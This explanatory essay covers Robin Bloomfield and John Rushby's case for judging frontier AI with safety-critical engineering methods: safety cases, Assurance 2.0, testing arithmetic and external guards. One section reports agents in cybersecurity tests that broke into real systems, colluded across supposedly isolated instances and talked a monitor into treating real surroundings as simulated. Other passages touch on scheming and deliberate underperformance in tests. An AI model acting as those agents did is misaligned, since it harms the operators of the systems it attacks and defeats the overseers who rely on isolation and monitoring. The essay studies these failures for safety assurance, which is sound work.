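# Robin Bloomfield's argument for applying safety-critical engineering practice to frontier AI

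## Who Robin Bloomfield is and what he proposes for frontier AI

Robin Bloomfield is Professor of System and Software Dependability at City St George's, University of London. Since the 1970s he has worked on how to justify relying on a computer whose failure could kill people, first in nuclear power stations and later in railways and other infrastructure. More recently he has turned to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. He writes about it mostly with John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. They argue that people should judge frontier AI the way these industries judge their systems, by assessing the whole system in its setting and basing their judgement on a written argument that sceptics have tried to refute.

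Bloomfield and Rushby wrote *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) for a conference that the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, held in Berkeley, California, in November 2024. They name three ways in which AI assurance, the work of establishing justified confidence in a system, could fail. It could address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims to the public and other stakeholders.

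Bloomfield and Rushby thought the first two were already happening. The scientific report for the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 excluded "narrow" AI, the kind that companies build into particular products. They replied that companies might now put general-purpose models into those same products, so the hazards of those products are also hazards of frontier AI. As for techniques, the company and government safety plans they examined relied on methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Such methods give very low confidence.

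The rest of the paper follows four questions.

*What is the system?* Safety depends on both a mechanism and its surroundings, because the harm happens in the surroundings. The US aviation regulator therefore certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. For an AI service, the system also includes the users and the infrastructure that delivers the service, down to how the company sends out updates.

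Someone has to decide how good a system must be, which means saying which failures matter and how often they are tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as a social and political decision as much as a technical one.

An aircraft system whose failure would be catastrophic may have to fail less than once in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers need different methods to build and justify such a system, because applying ordinary software practice more diligently would not make it reliable enough.

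The claim that a system rarely fails is separate from how confident we should be in that claim. A regulator who is 95% confident in each of many such claims should expect about one in twenty to be wrong.

### Reactors and trading floors

Bloomfield joined the Central Electricity Generating Board, which then ran the power stations of England and Wales, as a research officer in 1976. He worked on the design and validation of control and safety systems for nuclear plants. He left in 1987 and became a founder of Adelard, a consultancy on the safety of computer-based systems. He has been a professor since 2000 and headed the university's Centre for Software Reliability from 2003 to 2011, but his university profile says he spends most of his time at Adelard. NCC Group, a cyber security company, bought Adelard on 21 April 2022, according to its announcement, *Acquisition of Adelard LLP*. Bloomfield,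 by then a partner, took a senior position at NCC, according to Girlings, the law firm that worked on the sale.

Much of Bloomfield's early reputation comes from his work on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. He and Rushby count themselves among the first to propose such structured cases. In 1998, Bishop and Bloomfield set out a way to produce them in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*. By then, standards required explicit safety cases for military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear plants.

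Bloomfield was also early to work on AI. In February 1988 he and W. D. Ehrenberger published "Validation and licensing of intelligent software" in an International Atomic Energy Agency volume on the nuclear industry. Rushby wrote a report on assurance for AI software the same year.

Bloomfield later drew on nuclear practice to study financial markets. For a British government study of computer trading, Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012), in *Computer trading and systemic risk*, compared a market crash with a reactor accident. (Anne Wetherilt worked at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity.) Both industries use automatic controls that halt or slow operations when a measurement crosses a threshold. The nuclear industry also specifies how likely a protection system may be to fail when the plant needs it, and how often it may shut the plant down for no reason. Bloomfield and Wetherilt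 summed up the British nuclear approach to assuring protection software as "Do everything and do it at least twice". They found no formal equivalent of these requirements in finance, and no numerical targets for the risk of a crash.

The paper carefully sets out how markets differ from reactors. A reactor is static, belongs to one licensed operator and has a physical state that a few instruments can track. A market adapts quickly, observers can only partly tell its state, and traders may change their behaviour in response to the controls meant to restrain them. The paper ends with questions because the terms of the study ruled out policy recommendations. On most of these differences, frontier AI looks more like the market than the reactor, and the same difficulty comes up again in Bloomfield's work with Rushby.

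### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Stroud (2026), a colleague of Bloomfield's at Adelard, uses a car as an example in the talk *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*. The claim is that the car is roadworthy. The evidence is a certificate from the MOT, Britain's annual vehicle inspection, which records that the car passed on 14 April 2026 and that the inspector noted a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp.

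An argument that the car is safe today because it passed on that date depends on the inspection covering the parts whose failure is dangerous, on nothing having broken since, and on the nail not letting the tyre down. Any of these could be false even if the certificate is genuine. An assurance case is the same kind of argument extended to other properties, such as security.

Britain came to rely on such arguments because lists of rules had not kept up with technology. Stroud recounts that until the mid-1970s, workplace safety law consisted of many detailed rules, most of them written after something had gone wrong. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals and left companies to decide how to meet them, so they had to explain why their approach was safe. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's report led to a requirement that offshore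 operators submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable.

The effectiveness of safety cases is less certain than their wide use suggests. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that such evidence is hard to produce for rare accidents. Critics say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very difficult to write or review. Practitioners mostly consider them effective. Bloomfield's recommendation therefore draws on long professional experience, and no controlled comparison exists to show whether safety cases work.

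### Eight steps, with an autopilot

The safety case comes at the end of a longer process, which Bloomfield and Rushby simplify into eight steps, using an aircraft's autopilot as the running example.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aeroplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each one fails, and the people and other systems that the autopilot deals with.
2. They write the system requirements, which say what the autopilot must achieve and leave open how. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, it must keep the aeroplane within a certain range of heights.
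3. They carry out a hazard analysis, a search for circumstances that could lead to harm. The nose pitching down without a command is one.
4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the system and limit how often it may fail. The worst failures should not be expected even once in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type. This step also covers defence in depth, several layers of protection arranged so that no single fault causes a catastrophe.
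5. They validate the requirements, which means checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. This often sends them back a few steps. A fire-suppression system for the electronics bay removes one hazard, but it can itself fail, and that is a new one. They go round until the list stops changing.
6. They write the specification, which says how the autopilot will work. Anyone who notices a new danger at this stage reports it to the systems engineers, who may reopen step 5.
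7. They build the autopilot and verify it: they show that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. They can do this before the flight, by analysis, or during it, with a guard, a separate and usually simpler component that checks the autopilot's behaviour and blocks unsafe results.
8. They assemble an assurance case, which argues that all of this, as actually carried out, is enough to support the top claim about safety. Whoever decides whether the aeroplane may enter service can then challenge it.

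An undetected programming error would be a failure of step 7. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from such a failure, although the industry verifies its software with fairly elementary methods, mainly code review, automated code analysis, and testing. They attribute the failures to step 5, and say that mistakes in the first four steps and in the responsible organisations often contributed to them.

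Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor, which measured the angle at which the wing met the air. The software worked as designed, but its designers had not dealt with how likely that sensor was to fail or what would happen to the aeroplane if it did.

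The paper supports this sweeping generalisation with a single case and no accident statistics. The generalisation also depends on engineers understanding how the system works. Step 7 works for an autopilot because engineers know how conventional software operates. They don't have that knowledge of a system that has learned its behaviour from data, so steps 6 and 7 become difficult, and nobody yet knows how to do them. Developers of foundation models, general-purpose models such as large language models on which many applications are built, also do not know where their models will be used. Steps 1 to 5, the part of the process that fails in aviation, are therefore left to the people who build the applications.

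Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the traditional approach hard to apply. They still want developers to try it on representative applications, both ordinary ones and the worst imaginable, and to focus mainly on steps 3, 4 and 5. They say AI companies should work with application developers on designs that surround the model with guards and other protection. The companies and developers should set out their reasoning in an assurance case under Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's own stricter method for building and challenging such cases.

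They exempt only one AI proposal, "Guaranteed Safe AI", from much of their criticism. This 2024 research agenda combines a formal statement of what counts as safe, a model of the world, and a verifier. But they find only steps 1, 4 and 7 in it. Hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall assurance case are missing or at best implicit, and they consider these three the most important and the most prone to failure.

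In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that attention has drifted from the safe use of AI to "safe AI", and that safe use should come first. They ask governments to focus regulation on the deployed system and its application, and to encourage assurance cases at that level.

### How safety cases reached frontier AI

AI developers had started instead with safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for measuring and limiting the dangers of their models. OpenAI published one in 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing their own before the next summit, in early 2025. By October 2024, four had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller developer.

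Buhl and Sett's paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how a framework differs from a safety case. A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. The safety case must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays within the company's limits is safe enough. Their illustrative sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Its argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. They do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

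The UK institute also took up the idea. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues counted more than 11 published frameworks, but wrote that full and correct safety cases were not yet possible because researchers did not know how to make a robust argument that a frontier system is safe. They were unsure how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence, and whether future models might deliberately underperform in tests. In February 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, to a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do harm through cyber misuse.

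Google DeepMind went further than most developers and published a safety case in 2025. The company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised it as unusually explicit for the field, but could not tell whether it had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was only a research exercise.

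Frontier developers were not routinely publishing safety cases by the second half of 2026. In August, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that these developers do not provide safety cases for their models that customers could build into their own. They had worked through the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. For the supplier's side of the argument, they used the scheming safety case that Google DeepMind had written for internal deployment.

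## Why he says testing and aligning a model are not enough

The AI safety plans that Bloomfield and Rushby examined in 2024 relied mainly on testing a model and adjusting it until it behaved better. In their report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), they argue that this cannot establish that a serious failure is very rare, partly because anyone can conclude only a little from a successful test.

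### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose engineers run a system for n hours and it never fails. If they know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about one half.

The calculation behind this figure assumes that the system fails at some constant rate and that, before the test, every rate seems equally likely. A system that fails λ times an hour on average has a probability of e^(−λt) of running for t hours without failing. Averaging over all the rates gives a system that has survived n hours a probability of n/(n + m) of surviving m more. That probability is one half when m = n and one in eleven, or about 9%, when m = 10n.

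Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from the service life of an aircraft type, which can amount to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. To support by testing alone a claim that a system meets this target, engineers would have to run it for about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Even if no copy failed, there would be only about a 50% chance of another billion hours without a failure.

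Most systems don't need to be that reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby sketch a four-level scale. The last column below applies the same arithmetic to each level, taking the rates as failures per hour.

| Assurance | Failure rate | Where it might apply | Testing needed on one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | One in a thousand | Lower levels of existing industrial standards | Six weeks |
| Modest | One in a million | Lower levels of existing industrial standards | 115 years |
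| Strong | One in a billion | Fatal accidents in aircraft and cars | 115,000 years |
| Exceptional | One in a trillion | Threats to humanity's survival | 115 million years |

They call these figures speculative, because the right level depends on how many systems are in use and what harm they can do.

The number of test hours needed is less of an obstacle for AI than for aircraft, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. A thousand copies complete a million hours in six weeks. But the hours count as evidence only if the testers draw their tests at random from the situations the system will meet in use and judge every result correctly. They also need reason to think the future will resemble the past. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the usual ways of benchmarking AI are not statistically valid testing of this kind.

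### What engineers know before the test

Airliners are approved anyway because engineers have studied how the software works and have reasons to believe that it contains few faults or none. An assessor who is 95% confident in that work thinks there is a 5% chance that faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if the system then runs for n hours without failing, the assessor can expect it to run for about another 10n hours without failing.

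The method behind this is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies and assumes the worst about everything else. Researchers at Bloomfield's university are still extending it. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep working.

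A simplified version shows how much difference the prior belief makes. Let the system be free of faults with probability 0.95. If it does have faults, let x be its chance of getting through n hours, so that its chance of getting through 11n hours is x^11. Once the system has passed n hours, the probability that it passes 10n more is

(0.95 + 0.05x^11) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

Nobody knows x, so the assessor picks the value that makes the answer worst, about 0.78, and gets 96%. When the assessor started from ignorance, the answer was 9%. Nearly all of the 96% comes from the starting figure of 95%, so the result is only as good as the engineers' grounds for that figure.

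Possible perfection also helps the assessor when the tests are too much alike, so that a long run of passes may reveal little about how the system will behave elsewhere. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system so simple that an assessor is 70% confident it has no faults. More passed tests can then never reduce the assessor's confidence that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whereas they eventually do in an example that leaves out the possibility of perfection.

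Bootstrapping further reduces the testing needed. A billion hours is the total for a whole fleet over its lifetime, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year. If they will fly 100,000 hours between them, engineers initially need confidence in only those hours. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of tests are enough, which takes about 14 months on one test rig or six weeks on ten. If the year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours can support a claim about the next million.

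*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the same approach for self-driving cars, where a staged release limits the risk while there is still little evidence. It also covers cars whose software changes, but the assessor must then assume that the change is an improvement. That is a large assumption for an AI model whose developer retrains it every few months.

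Phil Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, but accepts it where engineers have good grounds for their prior confidence. He also points out that the first users run a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and reply that the risk is acceptable from the start and that the estimated risk falls as experience accumulates.

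### Why a trained model offers no such start

If the assessor has no grounds for thinking the system free of faults, the 95% drops out of the formula and the probability becomes x^10, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. An assessor who assumes the worst then has no guarantee, however many tests the system has passed.

Machine learning puts assessors close to that position. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, often billions of them, until the network does well on a set of examples. Developers hope the network will do equally well on similar cases, but they have no strong method to guarantee this and usually no specification to check the network against. Choosing the training data carefully helps less than one might expect. If a developer removes race from the data to prevent racial bias, the network may use people's postcodes as a substitute.

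Bloomfield and Rushby go further and maintain that language models have no model of the world, only statistical associations. This claim is much more disputable, and they themselves cite research that found features inside such models corresponding to concepts. Their argument does not depend on it, because engineers who cannot explain why a component works lack the prior confidence, whether or not the component has a model of the world.

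More training can remove the failures that testers find. How much this helps depends on whether a system has a few common faults or very many rare ones. Koopman compares two systems that both fail seriously about once in a million uses. The first has 100 faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses, and the second has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion. After a billion uses, testers will have seen practically every fault in the first system but only 1% of those in the second. If developers fixed all the faults found, the second system would still fail 99% as often as before.

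Bloomfield and Rushby think language models have very many rare faults, so they expect minor failures to become less frequent as models improve, while serious ones hardly decline. They present no measurements of language models to support this.

### Guards in place of trust

The alternative is to trust the AI component as little as possible and make the system around it safe. Engineers have long been just as wary of off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin. Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which seeks assurance in the AI component itself through training, tuning and testing. Most real designs fall somewhere between the two, depending on how much the assurance case relies on the model behaving well.

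People can keep a system such as a nuclear reactor safe without following everything that happens inside it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to tell whether the core is in a safe state. A fairly simple guard can monitor these and act on them.

Nuclear plants usually have several layers of protection. A control system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes when needed to keep it within safe bounds while it keeps running. If both fail, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target. The other two make emergency shutdowns less likely, because these are disruptive and expensive.

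Some AI systems fit this pattern well. If a drone is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect that it is leaving and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The safety claim then does not depend on how well the AI pilot performs. Guards also work where checking an answer is easier than finding one. For instance, a language model can translate a written requirement into a formal notation, and a conventional tool can analyse the result and return any errors to the model until the translation passes.

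A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard has to recognise what is on the road, which may itself require machine learning. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software's output could have made the same mistake. An emergency brake with simple sensors avoids this dependence, but it reacts abruptly and prevents only some kinds of accident.

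Designers can also add a second AI system with different software and training data, which engineers call a diverse component. If each system fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against multiplying the rates this way, because nobody can feasibly show that the failures are independent and some situations are hard for any system. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her for several yards. Probably no one's test set included such a case. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore use diverse AI components only to reduce how often the crude, well-understood backup has to act.

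Designers should also plan for recovery. A faulty train can stop, leave service and return after repairs, and the railway can revise its signalling after a crash. In aviation, airlines report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the regulator can order repairs or ground the fleet. But recovery is little help when a harm is irreversible, and for those risks Bloomfield and Rushby recommend early warnings and the study of near misses.

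In a chatbot or a general-purpose agent, a single model perceives, forms a picture of the world and chooses actions. Guardrails that developers train into that model share its mistakes, so Bloomfield and Rushby compared relying on them to having a fox guard the henhouse. They prefer to add an external guard with its own AI perception. But they rate the assurance it provides as weak, which on their own scale suggests about one failure in a thousand. Their remedy is therefore least effective for general-purpose models, where they find existing methods most inadequate.

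### "Safe AI" or the safe use of AI

In their October 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby described alignment, the effort to make a model's goals and behaviour match what people want, as an intractable problem for such opaque systems. They concluded that we "should stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and instead build systems that use AI safely.

The same paper calls internal tuning of models welcome and necessary but not sufficient. This milder claim is the one their reasoning supports. If nobody can verify that a model behaves well, an assessor should give it little credit for good behaviour, but developers still have reason to improve that behaviour. Similarly, engineers design a reactor's control system carefully even though meeting the safety target does not depend on it.

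If an agent attempts something harmful once in 100 tasks and a guard misses one attempt in 1,000, harm follows about once in 100,000 tasks, as long as the guard is equally effective against every kind of attempt. If training made the attempts ten times rarer, harm would follow once in a million tasks.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their alternative is difficult. A guard for a system that depends on AI for its whole function will probably need AI as well. A guard also needs a standard to check results against, and correct results are hard to specify for agents that write software, do research or handle correspondence. Some harms occur when the agent works as intended, for example when it helps a user make a weapon.

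Guards are even harder to design for a foundation model because its uses are unknown. A guard on a model that rewrites text may be unable to distinguish a user improving a letter in a foreign language from one disguising plagiarism. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to provide interfaces that let each application's builders add their own checks.

Nuclear engineers handle an endless variety of possible accidents by choosing "design basis" events, which are justified worst cases such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest object that might crash into the reactor building. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it may be difficult to list events that cover enough of what could happen with AI. Engineers can rank tsunamis by height and build for the highest, but they have no comparable way to rank requests to a language model, since a harmless-looking request may lead to more damage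 than an alarming one.

### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents communicated through a shared internal service that, as METR understands it, was not explicitly designed to keep users apart.

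Anthropic described four further incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the models had been isolated from the internet as intended.

So far this is what Bloomfield and Rushby would predict. The failures lay in the surrounding system, where a hazard analysis should look for them, and Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had plenty of runs, and it later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. But it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

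The models' conduct is harder to fit into an argument about systems alone. METR found that agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring worked, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Anthropic judged its own models' conduct misaligned. The models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they took harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company called isolation one of several necessary layers of protection, and wrote that Claude should behave appropriately when the others fail.

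Engineers usually rate a guard by how often it fails in circumstances that arise by chance. An agent that searches for gaps will find a rare weakness much more often than it would come up by chance, so the guard's reliability depends partly on what the agent is inclined to do.

Cooperation between agents makes this worse. Bloomfield and Rushby had written that only humans can form a team around a shared goal, and that people could therefore always cooperate to outwit an AI system that lacked this ability. METR found agents that assigned work to one another, and some that risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, but the broad pattern is clear enough that designers should not assume agents fail one at a time.

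The evidence on AI guards is mixed. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Other monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about this kind of shared failure when one AI system checks another.

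Training seems to change what models are inclined to do. In a simulated version of that incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement, but is cautious about how far results from a simulation apply elsewhere. Alignment is still worth working on, because fewer attempts leave less for the guards to stop. But 30% is hundreds of times worse than one in a thousand, the weakest level on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale.

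## How an assurance case is built and how confidence in it is judged

Training, tests and guards may each make a system safer, but someone still has to decide whether together they make it safe enough. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out a method of the same name for making this decision. They observed that the steps in ordinary assurance cases often show only that a claim is likely, which leaves gaps where flaws can go unnoticed. They wanted each step to work like a step in a proof, and they wanted the people who write a case to actively search for reasons it might be wrong.

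### A drug-dosing assistant

In an invented example, a hospital plans to use an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and proposes a dose. A language model works out the dose, and a guard made of conventional software checks it against the hospital's dosing tables. The hospital wants to know whether the assistant is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, build arguments from five kinds of step:

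1. *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise. "The assistant is safe" becomes "on this ward, for the drugs on this list, the assistant shows a wrong dose less than once in a million requests".
2. *Calculation* derives a figure from other figures. The engineers claim that the model proposes a wrong dose less than once in 1,000 requests and that the guard misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those.
3. *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts. The engineers claim that the guard is this reliable against mistakes in the units, in the choice of drug and in the patient's weight.
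4. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another. To show how the guard will handle wrong units on the ward, the engineers turn to how it handled them in a test.
5. *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to a document, here a report that the guard blocked all 5,000 doses with wrong units that the testers gave it.

The subclaims must entail the parent claim, meaning that if they are true, it must be true too. The three subclaims in step 3 don't do this on their own, because the guard could still miss a dose that the patient has already had. The engineers therefore add a side-claim, which states the condition needed for the entailment to hold. Here, it states that the three kinds of mistake, alone or in combination, are the only ones. The side-claim needs its own support, such as a thorough hazard analysis. The evidence is only ever plausible, so the conclusion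 is at most plausible too.

Steps 4 and 5 are separate because testers rarely measure what the hospital needs to know. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first claim "something measured" and the second "something useful". Statistics connect the two in this example, because a guard that missed one wrong dose in 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance of blocking all 5,000. The side-claim is that the test doses resembled the mistakes the model makes, and that the hospital will run the version the testers examined.

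Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger of skipping this distinction with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed the armour, because the figures covered only aircraft that had survived, and those hit in the engines tended not to come back. Taken alone, the figures had seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage.

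### Looking for reasons to doubt

Suppose a pharmacist notices that the model and the guard read the patient's weight from the same record. If a nurse has entered pounds as kilograms, the model proposes more than twice the right dose and the guard accepts it. The pharmacist's objection is a defeater, a recorded doubt about part of the case. It undermines step 2, which multiplies the two failure rates on the assumption that the guard catches the model's mistakes at its usual rate.

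Until someone settles the objection, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The engineers might refute it by showing that the ward's scales send weights directly to the record. If they can't, they have to change the system or the argument, for instance by giving the guard a separate measurement. They may instead accept a doubt as a remaining risk if it is small enough, but small doubts add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings from a code-analysis tool that people must check by hand, where ten might be acceptable but not 100.

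The goal is an indefeasible case, meaning that the people building it have answered every credible doubt so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. Some uncertainty may remain, provided they know about it and have judged that it doesn't matter. They can stop working on the case once it meets this standard.

It is hard to know when one has reached that point. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, list this among the barriers to assessing confidence: an analyst may wonder whether to trust the assessment itself, including the decision to stop looking for defeaters. The problem is worse for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby, writing mainly about conventional systems, say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. In the dosing example, the engineers might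 understand the guard that well, but not the language model.

### How much a piece of evidence adds

People can be confident in a claim after seeing some evidence simply because they were confident before. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which show how much the evidence itself contributes. One comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

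P(E | C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing E if C is false. The measure is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

The earlier claim was that the guard misses fewer than one wrong dose in 1,000. Suppose it misses one in 10,000 if the claim is true and one in 1,000 if the claim is false. If testers try only 50 wrong doses, the guard will block them all with a probability of 99.5% in the first case and 95.1% in the second. The measure, using logarithms to base 10, is 0.02. An assessor who was 95% confident in the claim before the test would be 95.2% confident after it, which is high, but almost none of that confidence comes from the test.

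With 5,000 wrong doses, the probabilities are 61% and 0.7%, and the measure is 1.96. This would raise an undecided assessor's confidence from 50% to about 99%.

The measure also exposes irrelevant evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which testers use to decide whether a result is correct. Its developers validated it thoroughly against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed. An assessor should give this evidence no weight without knowing more about the changes.

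More evidence of the same kind also adds less and less confidence. After many successful tests, another success is expected, so Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code.

### Why the probabilities come last

A decision-maker may want a single number for confidence in the whole case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating it. They altered the inventors' examples and found that every method could give implausible results.

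One example was an argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated each hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another example, one very weak subclaim hardly affected the result because 19 strong ones outweighed it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that such methods use probability both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, people settle the defeaters and judge whether the argument is sound before calculating confidence. They would reject a case whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete. The calculation also multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, so with 85% confidence in the hazard list, the example gives 76.5%.

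This reply deals well with the extreme examples. It is less helpful when a side-claim is merely doubtful, because someone must then judge whether it counts as true, and Bloomfield and Rushby give no numerical threshold for that judgment.

Their original, deliberately cautious method added up the doubts in everything that supports a claim and treated the sum as the upper limit on doubt in the claim itself. If the hospital's engineers have 5% doubt about the model's error rate, 3% about the guard's and 2% about the side-claim, they can be at least 90% confident in the result, however the doubts are related.

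But a large argument contains many doubts, so the total soon becomes useless. A more thorough case can even score worse than a careless one, since every extra subclaim brings some doubt with it. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending this method for general use, along with the alternative of multiplying the confidences. They now choose the formula according to how the subclaims are related. For three subclaims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, the formulas give very different answers:

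| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| Independent, and all needed | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Independent reasons for the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of row matters more than the exact inputs. Averaging is especially easy to misuse, because it gives 85% even when confidence in the weakest subclaim is only 80%. That figure is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a system will cope with whichever problem arises, but the chance that all three subclaims are true cannot be more than 80%.

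Bloomfield and Rushby use these figures mainly to compare arguments and find weak points, and give little weight to the absolute values. If a hospital needs a particular failure rate, they advise stating the rate in the claim itself, as in the dosing example, and arguing for it there.

### A trial on frontier AI

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and five colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce tried Assurance 2.0 on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber-misuse template. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on noticing new ones after release.

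Barrett and colleagues expanded this part into a claim that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring would detect the attack within one day, and the developer would revise its safety case within the next five and shut the model down within one more. A side-claim ruled out delays between these stages. Barrett and colleagues recorded two defeaters, which were that past attacks had gone unnoticed for weeks and that executives might resist a shutdown.

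Some of the probabilities in such a case are forecasts of what people will do. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to the instances whose answers varied least between rounds.

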